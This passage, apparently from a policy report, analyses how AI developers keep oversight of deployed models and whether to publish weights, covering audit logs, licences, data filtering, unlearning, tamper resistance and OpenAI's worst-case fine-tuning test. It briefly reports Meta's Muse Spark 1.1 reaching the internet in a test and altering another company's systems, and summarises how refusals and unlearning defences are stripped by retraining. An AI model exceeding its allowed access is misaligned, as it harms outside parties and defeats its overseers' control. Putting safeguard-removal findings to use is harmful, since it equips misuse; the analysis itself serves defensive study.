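Before delivering a model, a developer can insist that the customer keep certain checks switched on. A classifier can run inside a classified system, as the one that produces Claude Gov's risk scores does. That classifier would be more useful if it could block the worst requests, or if an inspector outside the unit using the model read the scores. It also goes out of date, because every improvement must pass the customer's tests before it can be installed.

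The developer can also require local logs that are hard to falsify. One method adds to each entry a hash calculated from the new entry and the previous hash:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone later deletes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match. That person could recalculate those hashes to hide the deletion, so an auditor should take away a copy of the latest hash at each visit. The hash is only a few dozen characters long and reveals no secrets. This method protects only what the system recorded.

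Auditors with security clearances can read a random sample of sessions. If one session in 1,000 breaks the rules, they need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours, a small expense for a contract of this size. To have the same chance of catching misuse that occurs in one session in a million, they would need to read about 3 million, so random audits are better at catching routine abuse than a single terrible decision. Anthropic's clearances took 18 months of vetting. A cleared auditor may also not be allowed to tell the company what the logs contained, so the contract has to name someone the auditor can tell, such as an inspector general.

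Finally, the developer can issue a licence that expires. The model's software checks for a file with an end date and the developer's digital signature, and stops working after that date unless the customer has installed a new file. Someone who controls the machine may be able to turn back its clock or remove the check, although keeping the decryption key for the weights in tamper-resistant hardware makes this harder. A bank might well accept such a licence, but an army would worry about the model stopping during an operation. The developer would therefore probably have to offer a long grace period, during which it could withhold new versions but not switch off the old one.

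## Deciding whether to release the weights

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the control that a developer keeps when it sells the model in other ways, and it is the only one of these choices that the developer can't reverse. Someone who downloads the weights may never have told the developer who they are, whereas an army that runs a model in a sealed data centre has at least signed a contract with the developer.

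### What publication does to the four powers

Suppose the hypothetical developer publishes the weights of the model it has been selling through its API. It can still see and block requests on its own servers, and identify and ban customers there. But it knows almost nothing about copies running elsewhere. A download counter shows how often people fetched the files from one website, but not who runs them or how many copies they passed on. The developer can't block requests on other people's computers or recall the files. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals.

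A licence does little to restore the control a developer gives up by releasing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Chinese users allegedly put Meta's models to military use, which Meta's terms prohibited.

Some of the lost powers pass to hosting companies, because the largest open models are too big for most people to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up at least 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips. Most users will therefore rent the model from a host, which could screen their requests and close their accounts. But a banned user can move to a host that monitors less or run a smaller model without one, and attackers have already run open models on hijacked cloud computers.

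### Recalling a hosted model and a published one

The US export control order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Anthropic and its cloud partners ran every copy, so no customer could keep using the models while Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards.

If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but everyone who already had a copy could have kept using it. Anthropic could also have published a corrected version, but attackers would have had no reason to install it.

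Stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, and a developer can draw users away from a dangerous model by offering a safer replacement. Governments could do more. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a US ban would reach Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and the cloud companies that rent out the necessary computers. He accepts that it wouldn't reach foreign companies and thinks reaching them would take cooperation with China.

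The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding Americans. He is probably right about a foreign intelligence service, which could copy the files on the first day, but his objection is less convincing for a lone criminal who would have to rent dozens of chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

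### Why companies publish

A market leader has the most to lose by releasing its weights. If half of the hypothetical developer's API business moved to cheaper hosts of the same model, the developer would lose $5 billion a year in revenue and save $2 billion on inference, so its annual profit would fall by $3 billion. A challenger with the same margins but only $100 million in annual revenue would lose $30 million from the same shift, which it might accept in exchange for worldwide attention.

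Publishing the weights brings users. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, went to open-weight models in August 2026. Most of those models were Chinese. But users don't necessarily bring revenue. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of the money spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The two figures are about a year apart, so the revenue share may have changed.

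Moonshot has found ways to profit from the attention. It sells hosted access to Kimi, and demand for Kimi K3 was so high in July that the company briefly stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. It then told investors it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in thezvi's *On Kimi K3*.

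Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Amazon rents out computers, so it can earn money when customers run a free model on them. Nvidia sells the chips and has a similar interest in free models. MacCarthy describes how Nvidia helped lead a campaign against restrictions on such models.

OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 but sells its most capable models only as hosted services. This lets it compete for customers who want to run a model themselves without giving away the product that earns the most.

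Meta has changed its position on releasing weights more than once. It published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but launched Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model in July 2026. By August it planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a Meta researcher quoted by Big Technology, said that at large companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft a few researchers usually make this decision, and "it can change next week". Customers therefore can't assume that a company that released one model's weights will release the next model's.

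Governments have their own reasons to encourage publication. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds an industrial motive, since cheap open models help Chinese factories and robot makers adopt AI, and their use produces real-world data that American companies would find hard to copy. As for the Chinese laboratories themselves, Shwartz Ziv said that "we honestly don't know why" they publish.

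Many customers want weights because they don't trust a hosted model to stay the same. The security firm Hacktron tests open models for this reason. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini worry that a government will restrict a hosted model, or that its developer will quietly add guardrails that make it worse at security work. Both fears seem plausible after the events of June. Releasing the weights also lets a hospital keep patients' data on its own computers, and lets researchers run safety experiments that need access to the weights.

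### Estimating the added harm

The harm that matters for the decision is the additional harm that releasing the weights would probably cause, called marginal risk. A model that helps with phishing emails adds little risk if criminals already have ten others that write them equally well.

OpenAI tried to measure this difference before it published gpt-oss. It delayed the release in July 2025, trained a version of the model to carry out malicious tasks, and compared that version with existing open and closed models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI found it no more dangerous than the others and released the model.

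One objection to comparing each new model with the best one already available is that the standard moves with every release. Suppose each developer may publish a model that is 5% more useful to attackers than the best one available. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the best open model is 63% more useful to attackers than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A developer can avoid this drift by also setting a fixed limit, such as never publishing a model that can plan a biological attack, whatever its rivals have released.

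Comparing an open model with a closed one is also misleading unless the developer considers the closed model's safeguards. An attacker who uses the closed model has to get past classifiers and may lose their account. Even if both models are equally capable, publishing the open one gives the attacker that capability without these obstacles.

The developer then has to allow for what other people will do to the model. OpenAI made a good start by training its model for malicious use as a test, and the UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the weights one of the two most important measures, along with filtering the training data. But an audit covers only the methods its testers know. Over the next two years, someone may fine-tune the model on better data or connect it to more powerful tools, so the developer needs a safety margin for improvements nobody has made yet.

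Staged access can give a developer better evidence for deciding whether to release the weights. The developer can offer a hosted version first, then give the weights to a few verified researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming happens. The hosted stage has to be long enough for outsiders to find problems. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July and planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. The UK AI Security Institute planned to run its usual cyber tests only after the weights were published. Tests run that late can warn defenders, but they can't affect the developer's decision to release.

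Finally, the developer has to compare the added harm with the benefits. If someone else will soon publish an equally capable model, the release mainly makes the harm start earlier:

added harm ≈ h × t

Here h is the expected extra harm for each month that anyone can download the model, and t is the number of months until someone else publishes an equivalent. If h is $50 million and t is 3, the added harm is $150 million. If t is 24, the added harm is $1.2 billion. These amounts are invented, and nobody can estimate h well for a rare disaster.

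Developers tend to forget that the same reasoning also reduces the benefits of releasing the weights. If an equivalent model will be out in three months, a release now gives researchers and small companies access only three months earlier. Developers also influence each other's estimates of how soon an equivalent model will be out. If each of five companies releases its weights because it expects the other four to do so, all five can call their own added harm small.

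A developer that is still unsure can keep the model hosted and release the weights later, since it can't take them back once they are out. It will lose some users and goodwill by waiting.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of t depends on how quickly open models catch up. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on a broad index of benchmarks and the release of the open model's weights.

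| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had grown by 29 days since its release on 4 November, one for each day that passed without a better open model.

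Broad benchmark scores may overstate how capable open models are. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was really about six months behind, partly because he expected it to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably better predict how it will perform on unfamiliar work.

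The gap is also wider for people with little hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that, on one index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best open model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

In cybersecurity, open models trail closed ones by about twice as much as Kimi does overall. Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

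The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar range for an earlier model, GLM-5.2. The model matched closed models released four months before it on 70 separate hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so open models seem to be catching up.

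The House committees argue that no one can assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity any longer. They cite an American developer's finding in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI, since a model can be closer to the leaders in writing exploits than on a wider set of tests. The ability to write exploits may matter more to someone with vulnerable software.

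### How long a closed model's safeguards protect anyone

A hosted model's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until they can get the same ability from an open model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers that blocked most cyber and biology requests. By 4 November, 148 days later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher overall score. Kimi may still be weaker in the areas that Fable blocks, and the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI found suggests that it is weaker at hacking. But if Anthropic designs a safeguard around an ability that only its own model has, it should expect the safeguard to lose much of its value within a year.

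The added risk from releasing a model's weights depends on how the model compares with the best open model from any country. When Amazon published Ergo, the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for 27 days. Judging by those broad scores, Ergo gave attackers little they didn't already have, and holding it back for another month would have protected few people.

Open models often have weak safeguards to begin with, so an attacker may not need to modify them. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and found that it helped with both exploit development and offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

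A six-month delay is still useful if defenders use it. Glasswing members could start using Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities in April, about five months before GLM-5.3 reportedly matched it. A company that needed eight months to install the resulting fixes would have been exposed for the last three.

Slow patching creates another opening for attackers, because a published fix reveals where the flaw is before the fix reaches users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 used Firefox patches that hadn't yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. If a criminal had run the model privately, no developer could have blocked the requests. Faster updates would help against such attacks, as would using the best closed models to find flaws before attackers do.

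The lag has little bearing on safeguards against theft, harmful advice or an agent's mistakes. A bank that uses Claude for customer service benefits from having its account monitored, no matter how many open models exist, because most of its problems will involve the model it uses.

### The House report and its critics

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. Their three main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies valued low cost, good performance and the freedom to customise. Uren, citing the report, writes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API.

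The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei equipment, which later led Congress to fund a $5 billion removal programme. They expect models to be harder to trace than radios, because a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. They also describe recent break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

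Lawmakers' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The lawmakers also want to bar Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

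Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supported the report and told Smalley that companies and utilities will always neglect security to save money upfront. Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (2026) reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore moving away from Chinese models. But SpaceX bought Cursor in August and builds its own Grok models, so Cursor also had a commercial reason to switch.

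Uren liked the proposal to build American alternatives but called the account of specific security risks "a bit handwavy". The chairmen warned that ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour in Chinese models, but Uren pointed out that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash had already taken sensible precautions, such as treating the model's outputs as untrusted and checking that nobody had altered its files.

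The Huawei comparison is also weaker than it looks on dependence, because Beijing can't switch off a model that an American company has downloaded, whereas Washington did interrupt access to two hosted American models in June. China could still withhold the next version or charge more for it. The House committees say that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

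Defenders of openness also argue that if only a few companies held capable models, everyone else would depend on them to test the models honestly and price them fairly. Published weights let universities and rival firms test a model themselves. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), an essay mostly about the dangers of open models, still counts such models among the few checks on concentrated power.

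The essay mainly criticises Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses AI risks at length without mentioning open models. It argues that open models would undermine most or all of the defences Amodei proposes, such as classifiers that block bioweapon instructions, because anyone who runs the model can switch them off. It also disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expects closed systems to become so superior that governments could use them to find and stop a terrorist group working with an open model. The essay objects that this would require watching almost everyone who uses open models, which few AI leaders are willing to defend and no country could do worldwide on its own. The objection is strong while open models trail closed ones by months. Kokotajlo's position would be more plausible if the gap grew to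 several years, but the surveillance would be no more acceptable.

Developers also can't recall open weights if outside researchers discover a problem. Many researchers may find a dangerous ability within a week of release, but attackers can keep the copies they have already downloaded. This is the best reason to check as much as possible before release, and MacCarthy criticises the US government for apparently leaving open models out of its voluntary safety reviews. In one test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's configuration error and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy doesn't think Meta's plan to give away version 1.2 justifies testing it less carefully. If anything, Meta would need to test it more, since it could shut down only its own copies.

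Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. In September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An American alternative would address many of the chairmen's worries about dependence on China. It would reduce misuse only if its safeguards were harder to remove, because a criminal could otherwise alter an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

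## Building safeguards into the weights before release

Refusal training alone won't make an American open model safer than a Chinese one. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to drop their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A developer that publishes its weights has to do most of its safety work before release, starting with the text the model learns from.

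### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the weights. If the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, a user who wants the model to know about that subject has to train the model on it.

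In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering training data for biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team, mainly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. The models differed mainly in how that text was filtered.

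The filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. If a document contained at least two of the terms, a small classifier could then judge whether it was really about the subject. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main phase of training, it removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. It used the classifier only in the final phase of one version, where this reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%.

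The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they built harder versions. On the version that didn't let the model compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

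The team then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, in 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. O'Brien, who co-led the study, wrote in an online summary that the models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

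Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A model connected to a search engine could find such material itself. The researchers point out that a person with the same search engine could find it too, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring when the person needs a single fact than when they need a plan that draws on 50 papers they can't understand.

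Filtering also works better on specialised facts than on general behaviour. A model can insult someone without specialised knowledge, and removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work. Filtering may therefore be least effective against hacking and propaganda, which make up most of the misuse that developers have caught and published.

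One reader of O'Brien's summary objected that a capable enough model could work out the missing knowledge from general science. The study can't settle this, because its models were weak even without filtering.

### Tests in 2026

Later studies used smaller models but trained them in several sizes, which showed how the effect changes with scale. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as weak at medicine as a model trained on unfiltered text with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only to a 30th. The model trained without the medical words and phrases also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably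 than an unfiltered one, so a model doesn't always have to understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that predict the properties of proteins. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and some already leave viruses out of the training data. The researchers found that leaving out viral proteins hurt predictions about viruses more in larger models, and barely affected their predictions about other proteins. But retraining restored the lost ability for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The missing protein data is mostly public, so an attacker would have few other costs.

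Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100. That seems too low, because it is the price of the retraining O'Brien and colleagues did, and their retrained models still scored below the unfiltered one. But most attackers could afford even ten times as much.

The dataset may be harder to get than the computing power. WMDP's data and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. But only the first attacker has to pay, because anyone who retrains the model can publish the result.

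OpenAI had less success with filtering. For its open gpt-oss models, it reused an earlier filter for weapons-related text and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections. The larger gpt-oss model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model for which OpenAI had not cut the biology data in this way. O'Brien finds this hard to reconcile with his own results and with similar ones from Anthropic. A likely explanation is that OpenAI removed too little, since half as many biology papers will still contain most of the important facts.

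A developer's statement that it filtered its data therefore means little unless it also specifies what it removed and how much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content "to reduce safety risks", but leaves tailoring detection to specific harms for future training.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. A common method, RMU, adjusts the weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random pattern, while activations for other text stay roughly the same. Circuit breaking similarly diverts the activations that harmful text would normally produce.

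These methods seem to hide knowledge more than they erase it. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences of this kind withstand only several hundred steps of retraining when outsiders test them. Circuit breaking also wore off when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on unrelated encyclopedia articles. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own customer emails could destroy the safeguard without knowing it.

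Circuit breaking helped where filtering failed, by stopping models from using dangerous information in the prompt. The two methods together covered more kinds of attack than either alone, but no combination withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt. The team also tried teaching its models false facts about dangerous biology, but this often raised their scores on questions about the true facts.

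Another approach is to confine the dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training and remove that part before release. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) explores this idea. Maiwald and colleagues note that this gives the developer two models from one training run. The developer could sell the full model to verified customers and publish the one without the dangerous knowledge, which makes the safeguard easier to pay for.

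### Training for tamper resistance and measuring it

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard by retraining a model or editing its weights. Some developers of defences try to increase it by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the model until the attacks stop working. Casper and colleagues warn that defences that survive several rounds of retraining tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

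Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had better results by starting during pretraining. They filtered out medical text, then interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting such text. To measure the effect, they retrained the model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. At about 1 billion weights, the results were:

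| Defence | Retraining needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

That is a twentyfold improvement over filtering, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to train the model.

The number of tokens needed depends heavily on how success is measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one, although it still did worse on medical exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues used exam-style questions to measure success. The difference between their 305 million tokens and Glarou and Jaggi's 0.10 million therefore doesn't show that one filter was 3,000 times stronger than the other.

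The true resistance of a model is the cost of the cheapest attack that works:

R = min C(a)

Here C(a) is the amount of resources needed to remove the safeguard with attack a, and the minimum covers every possible attack, including those nobody has tried. If an attack succeeds in a test, R is no higher than the resources it used. If it fails, the test shows only that the same attack would need more. According to *TamperBench* (2026), which offers a common set of tests, researchers who test their own defences often report that the defences hold for thousands of steps, far more than outside testers find.

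Attackers can also easily retrain a model for longer. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues use, one run on 305 million tokens costs about $50, so a run ten times as long would cost about $500. An attacker who has the data, hardware and skill for the first run needs little more for the second. A developer should therefore report how performance rises as retraining continues and how much retraining the most determined likely attacker could afford, not just that the model "resisted 10,000 steps".

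### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then trained one version to do as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser and another to solve hacking exercises.

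They compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The cyber version improved only slightly on professional-level exercises and stayed below o3. In simulated company networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, but wouldn't advance it substantially.

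OpenAI retrained only its own model, so the other open models could probably do better than their scores suggest, which would mean gpt-oss added even less to what was already available. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small datasets and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, limited to changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight adopted and one partly addressed. The review took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

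METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High" capability, though OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance. Being slightly less capable than o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below the "High" threshold. Outsiders can't check that, and o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. METR also notes that the test didn't cover the possibility that a well-funded biology company might heavily retrain the model for legitimate reasons and then publish its version.

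Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Their review of popular models went up to October 2025, so it doesn't cover the much stronger models released since. Developers may also have run tests they didn't publish.

The gpt-oss results are weak evidence about these newer models. In August 2025 no model in OpenAI's study could make progress in a simulated network without hints, but by the following year GLM-5.2 could get well into a 32-step attack. A developer that publishes such a model needs a new worst-case test, because retraining now starts from a much more capable system.

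### Releasing in stages and tracing copies

Besides hosting a model before publishing its weights, a developer may eventually be able to give users only part of the model. In a split deployment, the user runs most of the layers and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers, so it can still cut off access. But the two sides have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

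A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Locking a model to particular secure chips would work for larger models, but few users have such chips.

A developer can help researchers trace a model after release by building a watermark into its weights, such as an unusual response that identifies the model. These watermarks are harder to remove than the kind OpenAI built for ChatGPT's text, but ordinary changes such as compressing or fine-tuning the model can make current ones undetectable.

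Investigators can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one model descends from the other. This could show that a product contains a renamed Chinese model, which would help with the "AI bill of materials" that the House committees want. Comparing one pair takes little computing power, but mapping all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Tracing also identifies the model but not the person who used it, and investigators can't compare weights that a criminal keeps on a private computer.

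### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that still lack proven solutions. They also checked what the developers of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 reported about each stage of the work.

| Stage | Unsolved problems | Models whose developers reported safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data | 6 of 10 |
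| Unlearning and tamper resistance | Stronger methods; changing a model's beliefs without side effects; stopping models from using harmful information they retrieve | 0 of 10 |
| Tests after modification | Common benchmarks; which modifications to test; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models | 1 of 10 |
| Staged release | Protecting the withheld part; making split models fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical | 0 of 10 |
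| Tracing | Durable watermarks; tracing descent at scale; affordable proof of how a developer trained a model | 0 of 10 |

gpt-oss was the only model with a reported test after modification. Developers may have done work that they didn't report, and the six that mentioned data safety wrote anywhere from a sentence or two to a full section about it. Still, the stages with the fewest reports are mostly those with the weakest tools. If a law required tamper-resistant weights today, no developer could show that it had complied.

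The last problem in the table affects how much outsiders can trust the first stage. With cryptographic proof of training, a developer could show, without publishing the rest of its data, that it had left certain documents out. Producing that proof for a large model would currently take far too much computing power.

### Safety models shipped beside the weights

Some developers publish a second model that checks the first one's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy written by whoever runs it and classifies whether text breaks that policy. Other models that check inputs and outputs include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard.

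These tools can help a bank stop its customer-service assistant from giving investment advice. The bank can write its own rules and keep every conversation on its own servers. A small company gets a classifier that it couldn't afford to build. But the bank has to pay to run a second model and deal with its false alarms. A criminal can leave the classifier switched off. OpenAI acknowledges in its gpt-oss documentation that others will make their own decisions about keeping their systems safe.

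The developer can make the safe choice easier by including the checker in the standard installation and switching it on by default. That would protect against carelessness, which is probably more common than malice among companies that download a model, but it shouldn't count as a safeguard against bioweapons.

### Who pays

A large company can afford most of these measures. If a training run costs $50 million, a filter that uses 1% as much computing power adds $500,000. A worst-case test might cost another $2 million, which is 0.02% of the hypothetical developer's annual revenue but 2% for a challenger that earns $100 million. The challenger is also more likely to publish its weights.

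Developers can also lose customers by filtering. A model with little knowledge of virology is less useful to a vaccine company, which can download a rival's unfiltered model instead. Casper and colleagues accept that private companies currently have limited reasons to develop strong safeguards for open models.

Much of the research has therefore relied on outside support. The cloud company CoreWeave donated processors for the *Deep Ignorance* filters, and the team ran its retraining tests on Isambard, a British public computing cluster. Maiwald and colleagues also used Isambard's AI system, which the UK government funds. Companies that sell closed models have some reason to contribute, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model never learned. Anthropic, for example, employs Rathi.

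Companies that profit indirectly from open models, such as Amazon and Nvidia, could pay more and treat a worst-case test as part of the cost of attracting customers. Governments could also attach conditions to their support. If Congress funds an American open-weight programme, it could require filtering, outside tests of modified versions and publication of the results. It would need to set the filtering rules before training starts, because filtering a finished model's data means training the model again.

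## Checking a developer's safety claims against its deployments

Outsiders benefit from published test results only if they can tell which deployments the results describe. Developers make most of their safety claims in system cards (reports issued with new models) and safety frameworks (documents setting out how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release). A claim may be true of a developer's own app but not of the same model on a cloud company's servers. A customer, insurer or regulator can find out where a claim holds by comparing it with the inventory of sales channels.

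### The procedure

1. Copy out one claim, with its date and the model version it covers.
2. Identify which of the four powers it relies on: seeing use, knowing the user, intervening during use, or repairing and withdrawing the model.
3. Mark every channel, and every group of customers with special terms, where the developer lacks that power.
4. For each gap, ask what replaces the power and who operates the replacement.
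5. Estimate the share of traffic that falls in the gaps.
6. Decide what evidence would settle the matter, and ask for it.

In July 2026, for example, Anthropic said on its Transparency Hub that it regularly updates its detection methods, including classifiers, based on how people use its models. To do this, it has to see that use. It can do so in its own app and for many API customers, but not in the Pentagon's classified systems. AWS keeps the records from Bedrock, though AWS's reviewers make up for some of what Anthropic can't see there. For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic has its classifiers' results.

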